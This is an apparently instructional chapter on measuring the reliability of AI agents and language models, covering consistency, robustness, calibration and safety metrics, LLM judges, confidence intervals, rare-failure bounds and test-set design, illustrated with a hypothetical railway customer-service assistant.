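| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Every broken rule and how serious it was |

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. In the 165 GAIA tasks, an agent searches the web, reads files or runs code to find a short answer. The team also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, leaving out the 24 in which earlier work had found errors.

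Each agent attempted every task five times. It was also tested with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats. After finishing, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the run records for broken rules. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. An overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

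Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently when that accuracy is below 100%. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, so it would not need the separate measurement, but current agents are far from perfect.

### Two agents that succeed half the time

Suppose a steady agent and an erratic agent each attempt 100 tasks, and both succeed 50% of the time on average. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 50 tasks and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has an even chance on every task. A company could give the steady agent the 50 tasks it can do and send the others to staff, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the erratic agent.

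The Princeton team's formula separates them:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. The steady agent's success rate is 1 or 0 on every task, so each term is 1 and the average is 1. The erratic agent's true success rate is 0.5 on every task, so each term is 0. The chance of three successes in three runs of a randomly chosen task is 50% for the steady agent and 0.5³, or 12.5%, for the erratic one.

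One run per task can't reliably distinguish a steady agent, which always succeeds on the same 50 of 100 tasks and fails the rest, from an erratic agent with a 50% chance of success on every task. The steady agent succeeds on 50 tasks, and the erratic agent usually succeeds on between 40 and 60. Outcome consistency doesn't help, because with one run the observed success rate on each task, p̂ₜ, is either 0 or 1, so both agents score a perfect 1. A second run is much more informative, because the steady agent repeats all 100 outcomes and the erratic agent repeats only about half.

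The erratic agent scores 0 only if the score is calculated from its true success rates. When those rates are estimated from K runs per task, chance makes the agent look slightly consistent, and its expected score is 1/K, or 0.2 for five runs. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable. Replacing a score C with (KC − 1)/(K − 1) removes this effect on average.

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so evaluators should report outcome consistency next to accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, outcome consistency was modest at best, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied a great deal on GAIA. Variation isn't always a fault. The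 paper gives the example of a brainstorming tool, which should produce different ideas on different runs.

Two other common metrics for repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. They are like any-wording and strict accuracy, with runs in place of wordings. If an agent succeeds on cᵢ of m runs of task i, the estimates are

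pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k),

pass^k = average over tasks of C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. An agent's score on a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving every task, it would have solved only 0.5% of them in all five runs, and if it had solved the same tasks every time, it would have solved 34.4%. The actual 15.5% is between these figures, so the agent solves some tasks dependably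 and others by luck.

As with rewording, a stable average can hide unstable results. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times and got almost the same overall score each time (mean 67.28 out of 100, standard deviation 0.94). Of the 32 test situations, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only some of the time.

### Accuracy under changed conditions

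The Princeton team measures fault, environment and prompt robustness with the same formula:

robustness = min(accuracy under the change / baseline accuracy, 1).

If the railway assistant completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 when the booking system sometimes times out, its fault robustness is 72/80, or 0.9. An assistant that falls from 20 to 18 also scores 0.9, so the ratio means little without the baseline. Like any comparison of averages, the ratio can also hide changes on individual tasks.

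In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults and changed environments, but their robustness to reworded prompts varied widely. When prompts were reworded, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, while several lost a lot on GAIA. The team suggests that τ-bench allows only a narrow set of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question may follow a different line of search.

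The high scores for tool faults may partly reflect how mild the test was. The study's pseudocode injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiments followed the pseudocode exactly, only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of calls, or about 2%, ended in an error the agent had to handle.

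### Whether the system knows when it will fail

Referring passengers to staff when the assistant is unsure works only if its stated confidence carries information. Calibration measures whether that confidence matches the success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The evaluator sorts the N responses into groups, or bins, by confidence:

calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

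where bin b has n_b responses, a success rate of ȳ_b and an average confidence of c̄_b. The Brier score instead compares each confidence cᵢ with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The usual version is an error, so the Princeton team subtracts it from 1 to make higher better:

Brier-based score = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Suppose assistants C and D each answer seven of ten questions correctly. C states 70% confidence every time. D states 95% on the seven it gets right and 30% on the three it gets wrong.

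| | Calibration | Brier-based score |
|---|---|---|
| C: always 70% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| D: 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.88 | 0.97 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check. D's percentages are slightly off, yet a threshold of 50% separates all its right answers from its wrong ones. The team's discrimination metric measures this separation directly. It takes every pair of one success and one failure and counts the share in which the success had the higher confidence, which for D is all 21 pairs.

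An easy dataset can't support these metrics. If C and D answered every question correctly, there would be no pairs to compare, and an assistant that always claimed 100% confidence would look perfectly calibrated. Errors in the answer key also distort these metrics, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when the key is wrong. When the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved more than any other dimension. The mix of clear and ambiguous questions can also change which method of estimating uncertainty looks best.

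Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, dropping the tasks a model was least confident about usually raised accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better than random, although a modest ability to identify likely failures would be hard to detect with 26 tasks.

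### Why safety stays out of the average

For safety, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* first measures compliance, the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule. Each task with a violation then gets a weight for its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score combines frequency and severity:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those tasks).

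The team leaves the safety score out of the overall average because serious harm is too rare to change the average much. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the average, those catastrophes would lower the average by only 0.0025, which a tiny gain in consistency could offset. The team therefore treats safety as a separate, hard constraint that any decline violates.

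The safety score alone has the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. A company that cares about catastrophes should report the number of serious violations as well as the score.

On τ-bench, the newest models broke the fewest rules, and most violations had low or medium severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Converting the judge's scores to weights may understate the severity the judge assigned. Under the judge's instructions, exposing personal data is high severity and scores 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula counts those scores as medium.

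These results apply to agents that could change bookings and issue refunds. If the railway company tested an assistant that can only answer questions about fares, a perfect safety score would not be evidence about the safety of a version that can issue refunds.

### What one headline number can hide

An average lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. An agent that scores 0.5 for consistency, 0.9 for predictability and 1.0 for robustness has the same average reliability score, 0.8, as an agent that scores 0.8 for each.

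Averaging over items can also hide a failing cell of the audit table. Suppose the railway assistant gets these results:

| Kind of item | Items | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | 900 | 855 (95%) |
| Reworded questions | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Conversations that depend on an early detail | 20 | 8 (40%) |

Accuracy over all 1,000 items is 93.5%. Giving the three kinds equal weight lowers the average to 75%, and worst-group accuracy is 40%. If the company deletes the 20 conversations, accuracy rises to 94.6%, the equally weighted average to 92.5% and worst-group accuracy to 90%. Worst-group accuracy, the metric designed to expose weak groups, has then improved by 50 points even though the assistant hasn't changed. Any of these numbers should therefore be reported with a list of the cells, including those marked "not measured".

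*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, labels each task "go", "divert" or "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in all three attempts on 31% of the 48 "go" tasks and none of the 18 "divert" tasks. The average over these 66 tasks would be 23%, which looks like moderate success and hides the 0% on "divert" tasks.

A single number is still useful. A company has to choose one assistant, and a formula fixed in advance prevents it from picking whichever metric favours the supplier it already likes. A single number is also easy to track between versions. But choosing the weights requires a judgment about what matters, which differs between a customer-service agent and a brainstorming tool. The Princeton team weights the metrics equally by default and advises users to look at the individual metrics that matter most to them.

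The company can get most of the benefit of a headline number by setting minimum levels first. It might reject any assistant that promises a forbidden refund or uses early details correctly in fewer than 90% of the conversations that depend on them, then rank the rest by overall accuracy. Good answers about fares then can't compensate for forgetting a bicycle mentioned earlier, and an unmeasured cell prevents approval instead of being left out of the average.

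### Language models as judges

Exact match can't score a clarifying question or a ten-message conversation, and paying people to read every response takes time and money. Using a language model as a judge makes such items practical to score but adds errors. The evaluator can avoid the judge when a program can check the result of the task. τ-bench, for example, compares the final state of the booking database with the correct state, although this doesn't show where a failed conversation went wrong.

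Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's errors change a score. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge accepts a correct response, q₀ the chance that it rejects a wrong one, and θ the true accuracy. The expected score is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Suppose the judge rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts 30% of wrong ones. An assistant with a true accuracy of 60% then scores 66%, and one with 90% scores 84%. The judge flatters the weaker assistant and penalises the stronger one, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 18. An evaluator who has estimated q₁ and q₀ from responses that people have labelled can reverse the effect:

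θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the score of 66%, this gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 60%. The estimates need a fair number of labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with the same error rates, it took about 200 labelled responses to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores can become unstable with few labels.

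A judge's error rates may also differ between assistants. Suppose two assistants both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from each. If it accepts 10% of the first assistant's wrong answers but 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second's sound more confident, the assistants will score 74% and 82%. The whole difference comes from the judge, so the company should check the judge's error rates separately for each assistant it compares.

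*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured such errors in 21 judges, using about 541,000 judgments made in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The correction probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two measures, because the percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge's result on one kind of item is a poor guide to its result on another.

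Repeating a judgment doesn't reveal a systematic error. Two of the judges scored above 0.95 for repeatability but strongly favoured a response because of its position. When Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose the same position about 69% of the time. Earlier studies had found a preference for longer responses to be a serious problem, but it was very small in all 21 judges.

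Detailed marking instructions can make judges much more dependable. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gave judges a rubric for exam questions that stated what a good answer contains and how many points each part is worth. Cheap and expensive judges then gave nearly the same scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond to computer break-ins, judges with a rubric agreed closely with a security expert (weighted kappa 0.94), though the comparison covered 60 checkpoints and only one expert.

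Conversations are harder to judge, because the evidence of a failure may be spread over several messages. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) gave 21 judges pairs of conversations. In each pair, one conversation had a flaw planted in a single turn, and the judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Weak judges labelled far too many flaws as evasive answers and too few as failures to ask for clarification, so a company that used one to test how its system handles ambiguous requests could miss the failures it was looking for. Judges also did better on conversations they had generated themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had written the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had.

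A judge's rubric can have gaps, just as a dataset can. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation. People who read the transcripts confirmed 30 recurring problems, and the rubric had no category for half of these problems, such as failing to keep track of the customer's basket.

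The judge often flagged these problems anyway. In 220 test conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the basket or in confirming an order, and it marked 113 of the conversations down for brand voice. None of these problems counted as a failure, because the final pass-or-fail check used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not the judge's scores. The numbers come from one product, but the railway company could easily make the same mistake. Its judge needs a separate question for each claim, such as "Does the recommended train carry bicycles?", and the metric that decides whether the assistant passes has to include the answers.

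## How many test cases each property needs

Once the railway company has a metric for each claim, it needs enough test cases to measure each one reliably. After the audit, only nine conversations in the supplier's dataset could test whether an assistant uses a detail from early in the conversation. An assistant that does so 80% of the time has a 13% chance of getting all nine right, so a perfect score would be weak evidence that the assistant meets the company's minimum of 90%.

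### What a small cell can support

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If the true rate were at the bottom of the range, a result at least this good would happen only 2.5% of the time, as would a result at least this bad if the true rate were at the top.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 right out of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
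| 9 right out of 9 | 100% | 66% to 100% |
| 80 right out of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 right out of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

If an assistant answers four of five questions correctly, we can rule out that it nearly always fails, but not that it gets two-thirds of such questions wrong. If it answers 80 of 100 correctly, that is good evidence that it is usually right and that its true accuracy is below 90%. Halving the width of the interval around an accuracy estimate takes about four times as many questions.

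Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which assumes a large sample. For four out of five it gives 45% to 115%, and for five out of five it gives exactly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the formula on simulated tests with known success rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in tests with 100 items, and even less often in smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 38% to 96% for four out of five, or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact method used in the table slightly too cautious. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

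To show that an assistant reaches 90%, the company needs at least 29 conversations with no errors, because an assistant at exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. But an assistant with a true rate of 97% would get all 29 right only 41% of the time. With 100 conversations, the company can allow four errors, so the 97% assistant would pass 82% of the time and the 90% assistant only about 2%.

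### Failures that never appear

Suppose the company tests n independent requests for forbidden refunds and the assistant never promises one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the company can put the failure rate below 1%. To put the rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

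Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to public safety tests. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, so a model that never fails on it could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. But 299 prompts are enough if the failure rate that matters is 1%, and most of the eight test sets in the study are larger than that.

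The trials have to be independent. Kaur argues that a tester who adapts each attempt to the last has run one trial, however many messages it took. If five testers each hold 20 conversations this way and none succeeds, the company has five trials instead of 100, and the upper bound on the chance that another, similar tester would succeed is 45%.

The bound also holds only for the kind of request the company sampled. If all 300 requests came from ordinary weekdays, the result gives no bound on the failure rate during a strike, when passengers ask about refunds that nobody requests at other times.

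### Forecasting rarer failures from near misses

Few evaluators can run 30,000 trials for each claim. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a smaller test. For each query, they estimate the probability that a response shows the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many responses or from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. They then use the riskiest queries in the test to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

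Suppose the company tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest 1 in 100 have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. As the queries became ten times rarer, the exponent shrank by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that this pattern continues. For the riskiest query in 10,000 the exponent would be 2.25, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7, which is a failure probability of 2%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten riskiest queries:

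log S = aψ + b, with ψ = −log(−log p),

where p is a query's failure probability, S is the share of queries that are riskier, and a and b are the fitted slope and intercept.

They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments predicted the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

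According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the forecast depends on the line staying straight well beyond the tested queries and on the test including the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts labelled as toxic, to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. I would use the method to warn of failures, but not to certify that a failure is rare.

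In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a longer one, and 10% of those produce an extreme one, the probability of an extreme reply is 0.1%. Each stage searches near the prompts that passed the previous one, so an estimate can take as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial random process, and the estimates varied substantially when that process changed. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating the estimates as failure rates in real use.

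### Why 600 test cases can count as 120

Suppose the company writes 100 questions in six wordings each, 600 test cases in all. If the assistant doesn't know a refund rule, it will probably get all six wordings wrong, so the last five add little. The correlation r measures how alike the results within a matched set are. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between questions. With m wordings per question, the design effect is

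1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of test cases by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would estimate average accuracy equally well. If r is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, and the 600 test cases are equivalent to 120 independent items. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7 points instead of the 3 points that 600 independent items would give. Kish introduced the design effect for surveys in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

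Correlations this high occur in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation between questions on the same rule is about 0.9. Its several thousand questions therefore give only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error is 7.5 points, compared with 1.2 if all the questions were independent. Repeated judgments are often just as redundant. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same language model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

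An evaluator can allow for this by resampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) repeatedly draws questions at random, keeping each question's paraphrases together, to see how much the score varies. With few questions, the resulting uncertainty intervals can still be too narrow. In simulations of grouped questions by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

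The company still needs the extra wordings to measure strict accuracy, but for that metric it has only 100 results, one for each question.

### Comparing systems on the same items

Correlation between scores can make a comparison of two assistants more precise, even though it makes an average less precise. If both assistants answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference.

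Suppose assistants E and F answer the same 200 questions:

| | F right | F wrong |
|---|---|---|
| E right | 152 | 18 |
| E wrong | 4 | 26 |

E scores 85% and F scores 78%. If the company ignores the pairing, the difference is 7 points with a margin of 7.6, so F could be the better assistant. But the 178 questions on which E and F had the same result say nothing about which is better. With b questions that only E got right and c that only F got right, the standard error of the difference is

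√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here that is 2.3 points, which gives a margin of 4.5 points and an interval from about 2.5 to 11.5 points in E's favour. If each assistant answered different questions, the company would need about 570 questions per assistant to get the same margin.

Applying the design effect to such a comparison would be a mistake. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 responses, about 20 for each prompt. The design effect was 5.9, so the responses gave only as much information about an overall rate as 407 independent responses would have. But every model had answered the same prompts, which made comparisons between models more precise. The company can get the same gain in precision within a matched set by comparing an assistant's answers to the original and reworded versions of each question.

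Pairing can't separate systems that are very close in performance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Paired comparisons couldn't show which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

### Covering pairs of conditions

The audit left out most combinations of conditions because there were too many. Five factors, such as topic, ticket type, wording style, conversation length and type of tool fault, give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations if each has four levels. Software testers face the same problem with program settings. They often use a covering design, which includes every pair of levels from different factors at least once, because they expect most faults to depend on one setting or on two together.

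Three factors with two levels each have eight combinations, but four items cover every pair:

| Item | Clarity | Position in conversation | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | First message | Standard |
| 2 | Clear | Late | Typing errors |
| 3 | Ambiguous | First message | Typing errors |
| 4 | Ambiguous | Late | Standard |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of levels. For five factors with four levels each, the smallest design that covers all pairs of levels in this way has 16 items. The five factors form ten pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so the design must cover 160 combinations. Each item covers ten of them, so the design needs at least 16 items, and a 16-item design that covers each combination exactly once does exist.

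The four-item table has no ambiguous question with typing errors late in a conversation, so it can't detect a failure that occurs only when all three conditions are present. The 16-item design covers only a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of three levels. Some combinations are also impossible in practice, which makes a compact design harder to find. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) addresses that problem.

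A program with a faulty pair of settings usually fails every time, so one test is enough, but a language model may fail only some of the time. If an assistant fails on a certain pair 20% of the time, one item will probably miss the failure, and it takes 14 items to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating the 16-item design 14 times, with new questions each time, takes 224 items, still far fewer than 1,024. When an item fails, the company also has to write follow-up items to find out which of its ten pairs caused the failure.

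Researchers proposed combinatorial testing for deep-learning systems as early as 2018, and Pan and colleagues recommend testing AI with experimental designs that vary several interacting factors at once. Neither establishes how many of a language model's failures a 16-item design would find. I would use such a design to find pairs where the model seems weak, then write a full set of items for each of those pairs.

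### Dividing a fixed budget

A new item usually improves an average more than another run of an old one. With N items and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/R) / N,

where B is the variance between items' true success rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. Adding items reduces both parts, while adding runs reduces only the second. Zhou and colleagues found that about 80% of their problems had the same outcome in all five runs. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%.

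Repeats are still worthwhile when items are expensive to write. If a new item costs c₁ and a run costs c₂, the most precise average for the money comes from

R = √((W/B) × (c₁/c₂)).

In Zhou and colleagues' data, W/B was about 0.28. If an item costs £10 and a run costs 20p, the best number of runs per item is √(0.28 × 50), or about 3.7. Their models ran at a low temperature on programming problems, and W/B may be much larger for long conversations. The company should therefore estimate it from a pilot with two or three runs per item.

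A pilot can also show other sources of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance on MMLU. For the same budget, running each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot. On a safety benchmark scored by language models, the choice of judge caused 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt caused less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much.

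The company can divide its budget in five steps:

1. For each claim, choose the minimum rate or the smallest difference that would change the decision.
2. Decide what counts as one independent trial, such as a question with all its wordings, a whole conversation or a tester's whole campaign.
3. Calculate how many trials the claim needs.
4. Run a pilot to estimate how much results vary between questions, wordings, runs and judges.
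5. Pay for new items first, then add wordings, turns or runs where a claim is about them or the pilot shows that they matter.

Suppose the company has £12,000. A question costs £10 to write and check, and each extra version costs £4. A conversation with a matching single-message version costs £30, a tester costs £250 a day, and a run costs 20p to produce and score.

| Claim | What the company buys | Cost | What the result can support |
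|---|---|---|---|
| Uses early details at least 90% of the time | 100 conversations with single-message versions | £3,000 | The claim holds if there are four errors or fewer |
| Gives the right rule for at least 95% of reworded questions | 200 questions, each with a rewording and an edit that changes the answer | £3,600 | The claim holds if there are four errors or fewer on the rewordings |
| Asks or covers both readings only when needed | 100 ambiguous questions with clear versions | £1,400 | Success rates on ambiguous and clear questions, each to within about 10 points |
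| Resists attack | 10 testers for a day | £2,500 | If all fail, a similar tester has less than a 26% chance of success |
| Answers consistently | Three runs of the 1,000 inputs in the first three rows | £600 | How much answers vary between runs |

This comes to £11,100 and leaves £900 for follow-up items. The four-error limits apply to the first run of each item, since a passenger normally gets only one answer.

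The company buys one rewording per question because a second adds little information. At a correlation of 0.8, spending £800 on second rewordings would raise the effective number of questions from 200 to 222. The same money would buy 44 new matched sets. Extra scored questions within a conversation also add little, because they share its history. To test the effect of length, the company can instead put the early detail two messages before the final question in half the conversations and eight messages before it in the other half. It will then have only 50 conversations of each length, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

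If the company had spread the 1,000 inputs evenly over the 36 cells of its audit, each cell would have held at most 28. Even if the system got all 28 right, that would be one short of the 29 right answers needed to show a success rate of 90%. If the company had less money, it would do better to drop a claim and report it as "not measured" than to cut the number of inputs in every row of the table.

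## Checking test cases against real use

The railway company wrote its new test cases from its own idea of what passengers ask. It should compare them with real messages before it claims anything about how the assistant will serve passengers. Suppose it opens the assistant to a small group of passengers for a month and asks their permission to study the conversations.

### Sampling real conversations

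WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, uses two common precautions. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), users opted in, and the records contain hashed network addresses. Hashing replaces each address with a code, so researchers can tell that two conversations came from the same address without seeing the address. They can also count the codes to estimate roughly how many people a sample came from. This matters because a thousand conversations from 50 commuters are weaker evidence about passengers in general than a thousand from different people.

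Hashing doesn't protect passengers who type their names into a conversation. A program should replace names, booking numbers and card details with invented ones in the same format, and a person should check some of the results. Only a few people should be able to read the conversations, and the rest of the company should work from the counts.

A company that has no assistant yet can start with questions that people ask each other. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) found that climate questions on four Reddit forums closely resembled the ones people ask language models. The railway company could likewise have sampled emails to its customer-service staff.

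### Comparing the proportions

The company samples 1,000 trial conversations and tags them with the categories from its audit. Its 1,000 test inputs have a different mix of categories.

| Kind of input | Share of test inputs | Share of real conversations | Assistant's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, stands alone | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| Clear, depends on an earlier message | 10% | 20% | 97% |
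| Ambiguous, stands alone | 10% | 8% | 81% |
| Underspecified | 0% | 18% | not measured |
| Ambiguous, depends on an earlier message | 0% | 4% | not measured |

The average over the test inputs is 93.8%. To estimate success in real use, the company weights each cell by its share of real conversations:

Σ_c w_c a_c,

where w_c is the share of real conversations in cell c and a_c is the assistant's success rate there. The three measured cells contribute 73.4 points. The other 22% of conversations could add anything from 0 to 22 points, so the rate in real use could be anywhere from 73% to 95%, even before allowing for sampling error.

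The dataset has no underspecified questions, and reweighting can't make up for that, so the company spends the £900 left in its budget on 88 of them. The assistant asks for the missing detail in 53, or 60%. The estimate for real use narrows to between 84% and 88%, well below the original average.

Reweighting can magnify the errors in small cells. If the dataset has only ten underspecified questions, the measured success rate for that cell could easily be off by 30 points, which would shift the total by more than 5 points.

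### How much users leave out

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for coding agents. The researchers started with a public record of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and agents. They took the first request from each session and kept the 718 that asked for a programming task. GPT-5.4 then tagged the information in each request and in 1,229 tasks from two popular benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

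In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, or the problem plus minor extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks contained so little. The other benchmark tasks usually added details such as the desired behaviour or the steps that reproduce a bug. Developers wrote 87% of the real requests casually, while 94% of the benchmark tasks were written formally. The 88% covers only first requests, so it doesn't show how many developers supplied the details later.

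Kim and colleagues then wrote several versions of 381 benchmark tasks and tested seven models on a mix that matched the real requests. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops of about 9 points for bug fixes and 4 for new features. Some of the drop may come from the tests rather than the agents. A task that doesn't state the desired behaviour may have several reasonable fixes, but the tests still check for the original one.

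The versions formed matched sets, so the team could find out which differences mattered. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, while steps to reproduce the bug made no measurable difference. Casual wording had only small effects, even though real requests and benchmark tasks differed about as much in style as in information. An evaluator who finds a mismatch should therefore run a small matched test before correcting it.

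Logs can also show what kind of information is missing from queries. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) followed three junior researchers who used an AI research agent for two weeks. It compared the first and last versions of 203 queries that they reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 pairs, the last version contained new information, most often about the scope of the question. The study looked only at reworded queries, so this isn't the rate at which queries in general are incomplete. But such pairs are useful to an evaluator because each is nearly a finished matched set.

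### When the test has a different purpose

Liu and colleagues compared about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked language models with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark based on textbooks. A language model tagged each question's topic, the user's intent and the expected form of the answer. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among the users' questions. Up to 60% of the benchmark questions were fact lookups, roughly 40 points more than among the users' questions, which were more often requests for advice or help with writing.

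The differences in intent and form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so reweighting the benchmark by topic would not make it represent real use. The mismatch isn't a flaw in ClimaQA, which tests graduate-level science, but it is a problem when someone cites a ClimaQA score as evidence that a chatbot gives the public good advice about climate change.

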